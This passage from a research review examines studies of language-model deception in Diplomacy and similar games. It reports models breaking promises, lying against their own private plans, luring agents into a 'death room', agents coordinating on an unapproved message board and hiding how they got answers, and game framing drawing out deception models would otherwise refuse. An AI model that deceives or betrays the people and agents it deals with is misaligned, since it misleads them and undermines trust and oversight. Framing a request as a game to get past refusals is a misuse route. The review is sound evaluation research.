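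Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood the strategic consequences of different promises, keeping the easy ones and breaking those that would most limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out than others. A power can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and many of these models gave hold orders more than half the time. To keep a promise of support, a power has to name the right unit and the right move, and the harness does not list those orders for it. A model that forgot its promise or got the order wrong would count as breaking it.

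Promises not to attack or to stay neutral are therefore more informative about honesty, because a power usually has to act to break them. Gemini and Kimi K2 broke promises of joint attacks about equally often, but Kimi K2 was more than twice as likely to break a promise not to attack. Joint attacks made up 47.9% of Kimi K2's promises and 25.2% of Gemini's. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi K2, it would have broken about 40% of them overall, so the difference in mix accounts for roughly a third of the gap between the two models.

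The judges may also have overestimated the rates. The first judge is told to count phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements, although a player may use them to float an idea. It is also told to count conditional promises. If France offers to support Italy in return for Venice and Italy keeps Venice, France breaks no promise by withholding support. But the second judge's instructions mention only what France did, not whether Italy met the condition.

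To check reliability, the researchers had GPT-4o judge 50 messages at three levels of randomness. The judgements agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.5. This tests whether GPT-4o agrees with itself, and the researchers report no comparison with human judges.

The models' diaries contain some evidence of intent, but the promise study did not use them. Duffy and colleagues do quote one entry, from the game in which Kimi K2, playing France, attacked Rome. According to the entry, the French army in Tuscany threatens Italy, and taking Rome would prepare "for further expansion".

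The entry shows that the attack was deliberate. But it explains an order from the spring of 1908, and France had offered peace in the autumn of 1906. France could have meant the offer and later noticed that Rome was an easy target. The diary entry from 1906 would be better evidence of whether the offer was a lie.

### What do tone and tactics reveal?

Duffy and colleagues also measured how aggressive the models' messages were, using a program that classifies emotions in text. Over 20 games per model, messages from Gemini and Mistral Small stayed calm, and those from Qwen3 became steadily more aggressive. Aggression in Kimi K2's messages started high and levelled off in the middle of the game. For every model except Mistral Small, aggression rose as relations between the powers worsened.

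Tone is a poor guide to honesty. Mistral Small wrote calmly but broke more than three-quarters of its promises of support. A player planning to betray an ally has good reason to sound friendly, and an open threat can be sincere.

In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues told models which approach to take and measured how well it worked. They set up a position in the spring of 1920 in which all the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. Turkey had one round of negotiations to improve its relations, and its instructions named one of six strategies:

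- reasoning with the other powers
- apologising sincerely
- lying
- appealing to empathy
- appealing to fairness
- sending a fake command that posed as an official instruction.

DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played Turkey 20 times with each strategy. Mistral Small played all the other powers. A strategy counted as successful if another power stopped labelling Turkey an enemy, even if the new label was only "unfriendly".

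Lies and apologies worked clearly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which had little measurable effect. Duffy and colleagues report that lies succeeded 11% of the time and fake commands 31%. Fake commands also produced shifts more than twice as large as those from the best ordinary strategy. GPT-4.1 mini achieved nothing significant without fake commands.

The researchers conclude that Mistral Small may be swayed more easily by deception or displays of regret than by arguments, though they acknowledge that other models may respond differently. The experiment measured labels rather than orders, so it does not show that any power called off an attack. Turkey's apologies were sincere only in the sense that the researchers had instructed it to apologise sincerely, and Mistral Small could not see those instructions.

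*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* examines which tactics are associated with success in ordinary games. It sorts messages by eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring. A message can use several.

The researchers needed a language model to label so many messages, so they first tested several on 128 messages from Peskov and colleagues' games. Three of the researchers labelled the same messages by hand and agreed with one another at 0.68 on Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance. The best model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, agreed with them moderately well on average and much better than earlier crowd workers had. It was more reliable on apologies and compliments than on personal thoughts.

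Qwen3 then labelled human games from webDiplomacy. Each of the eight tactics was positively correlated with gaining supply centres in the same year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). These correlations are weak, and even the strongest accounts for about 6% of the variation in players' gains. Programs that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple baseline.

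Eventual winners used more of these tactics than losers, even among players with the same number of centres. This does not prove that talking helped them win, because a player with a promising attack has more moves to discuss and more allies to discuss them with.

The researchers also gave three language models 1,000 situations from human games and asked them to write the next message. Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A version of Llama trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 differed most from it, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models differed from people in how they expressed personal thoughts and offered reassurance.

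Further training on 18,420 human messages made the models more like people. The researchers chose messages from turns in which the sender gained centres, but did not test whether the trained models won more games. They also did not separate honest messages from lies, and counted false reassurances as reassurance, so a model trained this way could learn from lies that worked.

### Recording the plan before the promise

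Shi and colleagues built their experiment around the comparison in the table at the start of this section. Groups of five agents played one of six simple games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it would announce. They then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, before choosing their actions. After each round, they saw everyone's choices and rated each other's trustworthiness.

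In the diner's dilemma, for example, the agents split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering an expensive meal, but if everyone does so, they are all worse off than if everyone had ordered a cheap one. An agent lies if it announces the cheap meal while planning to order the expensive one.

The experiment used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. With copies of one model in each group, the share of announcements that agents broke depended heavily on the game:

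| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

The researchers then calculated how many of the broken announcements already contradicted the agent's private plan, which makes them lies by the agent's own account. In the cases with the highest rates, such as GPT-5.2 in the diner's dilemma, the share was above 90%.

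GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the volunteer's dilemma, in which at least one agent has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. Only 4.5% of its broken announcements contradicted its private plan. In 27.9% of all cases, it announced what it was planning and then did something else, perhaps because an agent that hears others volunteer no longer needs to. The private plans suggest that GPT-5.2 changed its mind in this game and lied in the diner's dilemma, but a count of broken promises would not show the difference.

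The results also show that honesty and cooperation are separate. In the diner's dilemma, copies of Llama broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each per round, almost the maximum if everyone cooperates. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, they began by announcing cheap meals and ordering expensive ones. By the fourth round they were honestly announcing the expensive meals they ordered, but each still earned only 2 points.

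An agent can do badly when the others treat announcements differently. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the Claude agents announced that they would order it, but they ordered expensive meals whatever Llama announced. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, even though the agents could see who had broken their word.

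### Can private text be trusted?

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* says that researchers can "directly observe the strategic arguments agents make to themselves". Shi and colleagues are more cautious. They call their measure self-reported premeditation, because a model generates its private plan in the same way as any other text, and the plan may not reflect the process that produces its decision.

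The experiment's design may also affect whether the agent's actions match its announcement. The planning instructions require separate answers for what the agent will do and what it will say, which could suggest that the two might differ. The software then shows the agent its plan before it makes its announcement and again before it acts. If the plan reads "announce cheap, order expensive", the agent may follow it partly because it is in the instructions.

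Asking the models for a plan makes it harder to know how often they would plan to deceive without being asked. The resulting lies are still real, because an agent that has a plan in front of it, announces something else and then carries out the plan has stated an intention it did not hold, as far as its behaviour can show.

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues later tested whether the earlier signs of premeditation came from the agents or from the design of the tests. They placed copies of GPT-5.4 in a resource-gathering simulation, with free conversation and no mention of deception or strategy. Even when all the agents' goals were aligned, the researchers classified 28.65% of messages as deceptive, a higher rate than among competing agents. Deception therefore does not depend on instructions that hint at it. But agents with the same goals have little to gain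 by misleading each other, so some of these messages may have been mistakes.

Observations outside games suggest that agents rarely write down an intention to lie unless someone asks for their plans. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes the AI Village, where a group of agents work with their own computers over long periods. The organisers ran 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and did not notice any case in which an agent stated in its reasoning that it would lie and then did so. They saw many false statements that served the agent's interests, but they avoid calling these lies because they cannot tell what the agent intended.

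Private text is therefore more useful for confirming a lie than for ruling one out. If an agent writes that it will deceive Germany and then does, an innocent explanation is unlikely. If its notes contain no such plan, the agent may have been honest, it may have made a mistake, or the notes may omit the reason for the false message.

An agent can also mislead others without saying anything false. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a two-player war game in which models can message each other. The models announced 41% of the tanks they built but only 14% of their missile silos. This looks like concealment, but the experiment could not fully distinguish it from forgetting to mention the silos. In Dharna and colleagues' collection, Markus Zijlstra describes Cicero's silence before a stab, which raises the same problem because there is no message to label as a lie.

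Researchers have also tried to build lie detectors for language models, but the results so far are discouraging, according to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. Detectors that work on one type of lie often fail on others, and it is still hard to tell strategic deception from a reflexive response. The post adds that these detectors assess only what a model asserts, so they would miss a model that conceals something by staying silent.

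In Diplomacy, researchers can test a model's intent without relying on what it writes about itself. Cicero's developers had to estimate what orders a human sender would have given if the conversation had ended with a particular message. With a language model, researchers can observe the model's orders directly. They could save the game just after England promises its support, end the negotiation and ask England for its orders, then repeat this from the saved game perhaps 100 times.

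If England sails into Berlin in nearly every replay, it was not planning to keep its promise when it made it. If it supports Germany in nearly every replay but sails into Berlin in the real game, something later in the negotiation changed its plan. Researchers could then add the later messages one at a time to find which one changed it. A near-even split would suggest that England had not settled on a plan, in which case its promise was overconfident rather than clearly true or false. Duffy and colleagues' harness can already replay a single turn, but they have not reported using it to test promises.

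## What did the public tournaments show?

Before the controlled tests with France, the harness's developers used an early version of it to stage public games between well-known models. The company Every launched these games as AI Diplomacy on 5 June 2025. OpenAI's o3 soon became known as a schemer and Anthropic's Claude as a pacifist, but a chart posted online in September 2026 reportedly showed Claude as the opposite.

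### How the games came about

Alex Duffy, then head of AI training at Every's consulting business, built AI Diplomacy with the developer Tyler Marques. Duffy thought that models had become too capable for most existing tests. In the launch article for Every, Duffy compares a benchmark to a meme. Somebody invents a test, other people try their models on it, and developers train new models on the best attempts until models routinely succeed.

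Duffy wanted to find out which models were trustworthy and which would win under pressure, using a test that people outside the field would enjoy. The first two aims conflict in Diplomacy because a well-timed lie can win the game. Duffy's account of how benchmarks work implies that developers who trained a model on the winners' games would also be training it on the winners' betrayals.

The line-up had 18 models from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta. Seven played at a time. In each negotiation phase, a model could send up to five messages, privately or to everyone. Some games lasted 36 hours.

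The team streamed the games on Twitch with a three-dimensional map, a synthetic narrator and a 20-minute loop of music Duffy made. About 50,000 people watched live, according to Every.

### Four reputations

o3 won most often. Every's newsletter (2025) describes a game in which o3 played Italy and misled several players at once for more than 40 game years. o3 told Germany, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they were allies while arranging Germany's downfall. When Gemini seemed close to winning a game, o3 led a coalition to stop it but secretly kept it from being eliminated, then won.

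Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025) also reports that o3 wrote in a private diary entry that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse". The article mistakenly calls the model "ChatGPT 3.0".

**Claude** models preferred peace, even when this meant certain defeat. In its announcement of the project on Product Hunt, a website for new products, Every wrote that Claude Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone—even when losing". In one game that Firstpost describes, Claude began as an ally of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but o3 persuaded Claude to change sides with the prospect of a four-way draw, then eliminated it and won.

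**Gemini 2.5 Pro** won one game. It built alliances and made rapid attacks.

**DeepSeek R1** nearly won more than once and became known for its threats. It opened one game with "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Every also noticed that R1's personality changed depending on which country it played.

Among the less prominent models, Duffy thought Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was surprisingly good at winning allies and planning betrayals. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, playing England, wrote 300-word messages and was eliminated early.

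The press took up the idea that each model had a character. Lacort and Alfaro wrote in *A programmer had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI models play* that the competition had revealed the models' "algorithmic personalities".

### A withdrawal that never happened

*Diplomacy Game Analysis* (2025), an automated report on a game from 17 May 2025, allows a closer look at how o3 played. The seven players were:

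| Power | Model |
|---|---|
| Austria | Qwen3-235B |
| England | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| France | o4-mini |
| Germany | o3 |
| Italy | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Russia | Grok 3 |
| Turkey | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

In the spring of 1912, Germany had an army in Galicia, which borders both Warsaw and Budapest. Germany had failed to take Warsaw from there in 1908 and 1909, and now it told its neighbours it was willing to retreat.

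Germany told Italy that its own orders were "set". The army in Galicia would withdraw to Silesia, with support from Berlin, and all other German armies would hold. In return, Germany asked Italy to hold its armies in Rumania and Serbia and keep all units out of Galicia, Bohemia and Budapest. If both sides passed this test, they could make those three provinces, Tyrolia and Vienna a permanent demilitarised zone.

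Germany gave Russia the same assurance about Galicia and promised not to attack Warsaw. It also said it could support a Russian move in the autumn if Galicia was empty after the turn.

Germany then moved its army from Galicia to Budapest and captured the centre. An Italian army sent to Budapest could have blocked the move, but Germany had asked Italy not to send one.

This was a broken promise and a betrayal. It was probably also a lie, because Germany had named the exact order to two players and told one of them that its orders were final. The report does not quote o3's diary for that turn, which might have confirmed the lie.

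In the autumn of 1914, Germany promised Russia that it would keep its army in Silesia and support a Russian move from Warsaw to Ukraine. Instead, that army attacked Warsaw with support from Prussia and took it. According to the report, Russia had believed the promise, although Germany had deceived it about the same border two and a half years earlier. The game file's name records a German win.

### Claude in the same game

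Claude 3.7 Sonnet was willing to attack when it played Italy. In the spring of 1901, it agreed with Austria that its army in Venice would stay put and Austria's fleet in Trieste would remain defensive. Italy kept its side, but Austria moved the fleet to Albania. A year later, Italy repeatedly assured Austria that their pact still stood, then took Trieste. In 1903, it also took Vienna with Russian support.

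Austria's move to Albania may have given Italy a reason to stop trusting Austria, but does not explain why Italy kept promising peace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is older than Claude Opus 4, the model that the launch announcement singled out for refusing to betray anyone. But less than three weeks after this game, Every described a preference for peace as a trait of Claude models in general.

Two of the other charges against Italy are weaker than they look. In the autumn of 1908, and again a year later, Italy promised that its army in Rumania would support a German attack from Galicia on Warsaw, but both times the army held instead. *Diplomacy Game Analysis* gives both episodes its top score of 10 and blames Italy for the failed German attack.

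But Rumania does not border Warsaw, so Italy could not have kept its promise. Claude, playing Italy, may have known this and let Germany rely on worthless help. Its discussions with Turkey in 1909 about acting against Germany fit that reading. Or Claude may have made the promise without checking the map, then found that the order was not among its legal moves.

Another top-scoring betrayal is Italy's elimination of Austria, which the report dates to winter 1907. The report cites no promise in this case and infers an alliance from the phrase "erstwhile Habsburg ally".

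The report's wording suggests that a language model picked out and scored these episodes. The totals for the whole game were 84 betrayals, 101 collaborations and 43 cases of a power playing both sides. If errors like these are common, the betrayal total is a poor measure of how often the models deceived one another. Even if the totals are accurate, they show more collaboration than betrayal in a game that o3 won partly by deceit.

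### How much do the stories prove?

The accounts differ on how many games there were. Firstpost gives results for 15 runs, while Every mentions "dozens of games", which may include tests and unfinished games. If the 18 models had shared the places in 15 games equally, each would have played about six times, too few to play all seven countries.

It is hard to separate a model's character from its position on the board. Every's published rules do not cover how models were matched with countries. The games between copies of Cicero showed how much the country affects results, and R1's changes of manner suggest that it can affect a model's tone too. Seven models rotating through the seven countries would need seven games for each to play every country once, and many more to average out luck.

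Every's staff also chose which episodes to publicise. They wanted the games to be fun to watch, and their Product Hunt announcement presented o3's backstabbing and Claude's refusal to betray as "one of our favorite insights". Turns on which o3 kept an agreement, or Claude quietly broke one, would have been less interesting to report. The accounts from June 2025 do not compare how often each model lied or broke agreements.

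Duffy and colleagues later counted broken promises, but not for o3 or Claude, so their figures cannot confirm either reputation.

The relationship labels offer some support for the picture of Claude as peaceful. The other models tended to label more powers as enemies as they gained centres. Claude Opus 4 was the exception, and Every says it "actually softened with strength". This is better evidence than an anecdote because it covers many turns. But the labels record how a model described its neighbours, and a model can attack a neighbour it calls friendly.

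A seemingly peaceful temperament could also reflect a misunderstanding of how to win. Every's published rules mention winning with 18 centres but not shared draws. When Claude accepted o3's proposal of a four-way draw, it may have been pursuing a result that makes sense in ordinary Diplomacy but was worth nothing in Every's version.

### What the models were told to do

Duffy calls R1's threat about the Black Sea "unprompted". Nobody had asked R1 for that message, but the models were playing a game of conquest. If their instructions emphasized expansion as strongly as those in the later France benchmark, models that betrayed their allies were roughly following instructions, and any that stayed peaceful were resisting them.

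By August 2025, Duffy was emphasising in Every how much instructions could change a model's play. Aggressive instructions made GPT-5 a contender, but a spectator who had seen it play only with the basic ones might have concluded that it always played meekly.

Claude Sonnet 4 did well with the basic wording, which also casts some doubt on the idea that Claude was too gentle to succeed, though it played against weaker opponents.

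Every announced Duffy's next public event, the Battle of the Bots, for September 2025. Entrants would compete for $1,000 by writing the prompts that guided their agents. Such a contest makes sense only if prompts can greatly change how a model plays.

### Scores from Diplomacy Arena

A later set of results covers some newer models. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists the best public score for each of 15 models:

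| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% |
| o3 | 58% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 54% |
| GLM-4.6 | 53% |
| Kimi K2 | 53% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 49% |
| o4-mini | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% |
| GPT-5 nano | 33% |
| AFM-4.5B | 31% |

CodeSOTA, which sells test environments for AI models, does not explain what the percentages measure or how many games they are based on. They cannot be win rates from games where all seven players are on the list, since those would average about 14% or less. They might be shares of some maximum score, or results from games against weaker opponents.

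The order at the top means little without margins of error, since only three points separate the first five models. A list of best results also favours any model that had several attempts. The gap between the top and the bottom is more informative. Five of the models also played in the controlled France benchmark, and they finish in the same order here except that Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash change places. Of these five, o3 is first and Llama 4 Maverick last in both. The agreement suggests that both rankings reflect some real difference in skill.

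Claude Opus 4.5 is one point behind o3. If the scores reflect success in the game, it did not sacrifice much to keep the peace. It may have played more ruthlessly than Claude Opus 4, or keeping agreements may have helped it. The scores don't show which, because they don't measure lies or betrayals. The list also leaves out the best current models, which have since overtaken all of these.

### The chart of September 2026

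In late September 2026, a chart of Diplomacy games with very different results reportedly appeared online. Its author said that Claude models lied and betrayed the most, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was by far the strongest player without needing to do either. The design of the games is unknown, including how many there were, what instructions the models received and what counted as a lie, so the claim is much weaker evidence than even the small studies of broken promises.

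If the chart is accurate, there are several possible explanations for the contrast with 2025.

The simplest explanation is that the models are different. Anthropic trains and releases each Claude model separately, so a newer one may not play like Claude Opus 4. The game from May 2025 suggests that Claude models already differed then, or that the same kind of model could be peaceful in one game and treacherous in another.

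The instructions may have changed too. A prompt that stresses winning by any means could turn a cooperative model into an aggressive one, as it did with GPT-5. If some models follow such a prompt more closely than others, the chart would partly measure instruction-following.

A model's opponents affect how often it can betray, because betrayal requires trust. A model whose assurances sound sincere will get more chances to break them than one that everybody suspects. A model that survives longer will also get more chances, so counting betrayals per game would make it look worse than one eliminated early. Counting broken promises as a share of all promises would avoid that problem.

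GPT-6 Astra's strength could explain the claim about it. A power that can take the centres it wants by force has less to gain from lying, while a weaker one may have to rely on persuasion. But this cannot be a general rule, because the most successful model in 2025 was also the one best known for deceit.

Finally, the chart may use a different definition of lying. An automated judge would count Italy's impossible offer of support from Rumania if it treated every unfulfilled promise as a lie. A judge that relied on private notes would miss any lie that a model did not plan in writing.

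Some evidence suggests that GPT-6 Astra can deceive when a game calls for it. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team has to deceive the other players. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, reports that GPT-6 Astra came first after 386 games. It finished 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, a lead that would predict winning about 92% of the time in a two-player game. If GPT-6 Astra really was honest in Diplomacy, it was probably not because it was unable to deceive.

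### Do models have fixed personalities?

The characters that models showed in June 2025 also don't match their behavior in other games. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* describes a study in which models repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or defect. OpenAI's models were generous in this study, and they came last in a final contest between the models. Gemini came first, and Claude, the most forgiving, came second.

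Claude's forgiveness in that study fits its peaceful reputation, but the cooperative OpenAI models behaved very differently from o3 in AI Diplomacy. The difference might come from the models, since o3 is only one of many that OpenAI has released. It might also come from the game, because two players who can only cooperate or defect have no third party to deceive and can't lead a coalition while secretly protecting the coalition's target.

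A model's behavior can also change within one game. King's College London's *Shall we play a game?* describes simulated nuclear crises between three leading models, all of which built reputations and then exploited them. Claude was the best at this, but only in scenarios without a deadline. It earned trust by nearly always matching its actions to its signals while the stakes were low, then consistently went further than it had said it would once the conflict escalated.

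The same strategy would have made Claude look honest to an observer who watched only the early turns and deceptive to one who watched only the later turns. A Diplomacy tournament would have to run long enough for a trusted player to have something worth betraying its allies for before observers could tell such a strategy from a peaceful character.

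## Does behaviour in Diplomacy predict behaviour outside it?

Even a tournament long enough to distinguish a model's strategy from its character would show only how it plays Diplomacy. Users have more reason to care how the model behaves when it buys goods, shares computing time or bargains for a client. No published study appears to have tested the same models in both Diplomacy and realistic work of this kind. The available evidence comes from comparing the game with such work and from other games that share some of its features.

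### What the game has in common with agents' work

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, point out that most common honesty tests put a single model in a prepared situation, press it to lie and record one answer. Diplomacy is closer to how agents increasingly work, alongside other agents and over many steps. Nobody scripts the alliances, promises or betrayals, and a model that breaks a promise must keep dealing with the other players for years of game time.

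O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, argue that most multi-agent tests are either fully cooperative or short and competitive, whereas real settings are long and mix cooperation with competition. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* makes a similar case for Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify hidden werewolves by talking. Google thinks the game tests "soft skills", such as negotiation, that future assistants will need.

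Groups of agents have also misbehaved outside games. Casey and colleagues cite a case in which about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board to coordinate, and some tested ways to hide how they had obtained their answers. Testing one model at a time could not have revealed the coordination.

Behaviour in one setting may not predict behaviour in another, even when the two settings are similar. Economists have long worried about this in experiments with people. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) gives the example of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. People are less generous when the rules also let them take money.

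### Does permission to deceive explain the deception?

Lying in Diplomacy breaks no rule and harms nobody outside the game. A person who lies in the game may be honest at work, and a model might likewise lie in the game but not outside it.

Casey and colleagues tested whether models deceive when nobody mentions deception. In their game, also called Four Bridges, four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and anyone who enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents who share one score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. The software reveals the death room to one agent, and the others do not know that anyone has this information.

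If the informed agent warns the others and all four spread out over the safe rooms, two eat alone and two share, for an average of 1.5 points. If it instead lures one agent into the death room and the other two spread out, it gets 2 points and its victim loses 1. But an honest agent can also get 2 points by warning the others and claiming a room for itself.

The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 games with eight recent models. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another agent. Grok mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent someone there. The researchers count this as deception under their broad definition, though it need not involve a false statement.

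These models deceived without being told to, but they were playing for points and may have treated deception as part of the game. However, O'Neill and colleagues found that a harmless-looking game was enough to draw out deception and betrayal that models would refuse if someone asked for them directly. Someone who wanted an agent to mislead a real customer could try describing the task as a game. Behaviour in games is therefore evidence of what a model may do whenever it takes a situation to be a game, rightly or not.

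### Does having only one winner matter?

A player that wants to win standard Diplomacy outright must eventually take supply centres from its allies. Agents that work for the same company seldom face such a choice, so betrayal in Diplomacy is weak evidence of how they would treat each other.

Behaviour in Diplomacy may be a better guide to how agents act when they represent rivals, such as two firms bidding for one contract. Models also deceive in games without a single winner, as Four Bridges shows. But the scoring clearly affects their behaviour. GPT-4 attacked its neighbours in the standard game and disarmed alongside them in Welfare Diplomacy, so anyone who wants to predict an agent's behaviour from a game should choose a game whose incentives resemble those the agent will face.

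### Are the models playing a part?

A model told that it leads France may write like a ruthless statesman, because its training text contains many examples of such people. One example of this comes from the simulated nuclear crises in Kenneth Payne's *Shall we play a game?* Payne (2026) notes in *AI Arms and Influence* that the instructions presented the leader of one country, Beta, as unpredictable. When Claude played Beta, it reasoned that its reputation for unpredictability would keep its opponent guessing. Gemini, in the same role, called unpredictability a tool. Neither remark is much evidence of how the model would behave without that briefing.

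However, developers give working agents roles too. An agent told to act as a tough purchasing manager may mislead a supplier because the role seems to call for it, and the supplier loses money even if the agent was only playing a part. Role-play makes it risky to infer a model's general character from Diplomacy, but it is less of a problem for predicting how an agent with a similar role will behave.

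*Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of verbal signs of deceit in Werewolf games played in Chinese, cautions that the earlier research behind its candidate measures does not show that they measure deception by language models.

### Do unstable results have any predictive value?

Models' play in Diplomacy changes with their instructions and opponents. For example, aggressive prompts made GPT-5 competitive. Models' behaviour in Four Bridges was just as sensitive. When the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, but telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model.

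A single rate of lying would be a poor summary of a model even if it came from realistic tasks. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine models in 28 professional scenarios, with and without an inducement to deceive. Inducements raised deception in every model, most of all in long interactions. Some models that were among the more honest without an inducement became more deceptive than others when given one.

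How a model responds to a change in conditions may carry over to other settings better than its average rate of deception. In Four Bridges, deception fell when the other agents had reason to suspect that someone was hiding something. In *DecepEval*, deception was less common in software tasks, where running the code could expose a false claim, than in medical, legal and financial ones. Both results suggest models deceive less when others can check on them, although the two studies used different tasks and measures.

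*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that takes existing games, including Cicero's version of Diplomacy, or invents new ones, then changes the rules, opponents or instructions to bring out a chosen behaviour. In scenarios designed to invite betrayal, five models attempted it in 49.7% of episodes. Because the system selected and altered the games for this purpose, the figure does not measure how often models betray partners in general.

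Gu and colleagues left Claude out because it refused to take part, but the refusal is also a result. It contrasts with how readily Claude models lured others into the death room. Perhaps Claude refuses when a scenario looks like a request for misconduct and deceives when it looks like an ordinary game.

### A conquest game with private deals

If Diplomacy reveals lasting habits, they should also appear in other games where players' interests partly align and partly conflict. *Cooperate to Compete* is the closest match. O'Neill and colleagues based it on the board game Risk and simplified the map so that negotiation would matter more and spatial planning less.

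Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret objective to control two regions in opposite corners of the map, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player can place troops on another player's territory to help them, and can open one private negotiation of up to eight messages, though no agreement is binding.

The researchers ran 1,136 games with six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. In 82 of them, one person played against three models. People won 41.5% of these games. When the researchers replayed the same starting positions with a randomly chosen model in the person's place, the model won 22.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model estimated to be strongest, won 44.6%.

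O'Neill and colleagues then changed the instructions of one player at a time, across 162 starting positions. They used a language model to judge how often that player deceived someone, based partly on the private reasons the player gave for its messages.

| Change to the player | Games won | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% | – | – |
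| Negotiate with one partner only | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| Demand better terms | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Ask for more troops | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

The evidence for each effect on winning is moderate. Every result except the one-partner result is statistically significant on its own by the usual test, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for five comparisons.

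When copies of Cicero played each other, restricting their messages made no measurable difference, but four of the seven players in those games were silent. In this study, a single silent player faced three who could still make deals with each other. That is close to the missing test of whether Cicero needed to talk to avoid being shut out of alliances. The drop for players who could not negotiate suggests that it might have needed to, although the simpler map gives negotiation more weight than it has in Diplomacy.

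The players told to deceive did so in four times as many negotiations, but the share of agreements they kept was only eight percentage points lower. Most of the extra deception must have taken a form other than breaking agreements, such as hiding an objective. Similarly, most of the lies that people labelled in Peskov and colleagues' Diplomacy games did not concern a specific move. The instruction to demand better terms also increased deception, although it did not mention deceiving anyone.

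The models were soft negotiators, as copies of GPT-4 were with each other in Welfare Diplomacy. They reached a deal in 94.0% of their negotiations, compared with 73.5% for people, and promised troops about six times as often per deal. People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the mixed group of models kept 70.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, significantly more than people, but it also deceived in 31.2% of its negotiations, more than the average model.

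These similarities concern models in general. Rankings are harder to compare because none of the six models appears in the France benchmark or on the Diplomacy Arena list. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast were about equally strong, and the other three, which were cheaper or non-reasoning models, were weaker. Diplomacy results show the same broad division between strong and weak models, but this comparison does not test whether the strongest models rank in the same order.

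### A game in which one team must lie

Blood on the Clocktower separates the ability to deceive from the choice to do so. Each player has a secret role, and the evil players know who their teammates are. Everyone discusses the evidence and votes on whom to execute during the day, and the Demon, who leads the evil team, kills someone at night. The good team wins by executing the Demon.

Patel filled each team with copies of one model. In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The evil team's Demon pretended to be an Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil. A teammate suggested that the Demon accuse it, since it was expendable. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them used a special power to confirm that the teammate had been evil. This made the Demon the most trusted player at the table, and it survived until its team won.

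The plan resembles o3's tactic in Diplomacy of leading a coalition while secretly protecting the coalition's target. Both required a model to anticipate what others would infer from its actions. But o3 chose its allies and could have stayed loyal to them, whereas Clocktower's rules assign the teams, and an evil player who told the truth would hurt its own team. Patel's results therefore measure how well models deceive and detect deception, but give little indication of how often a model would deceive if it had a choice.

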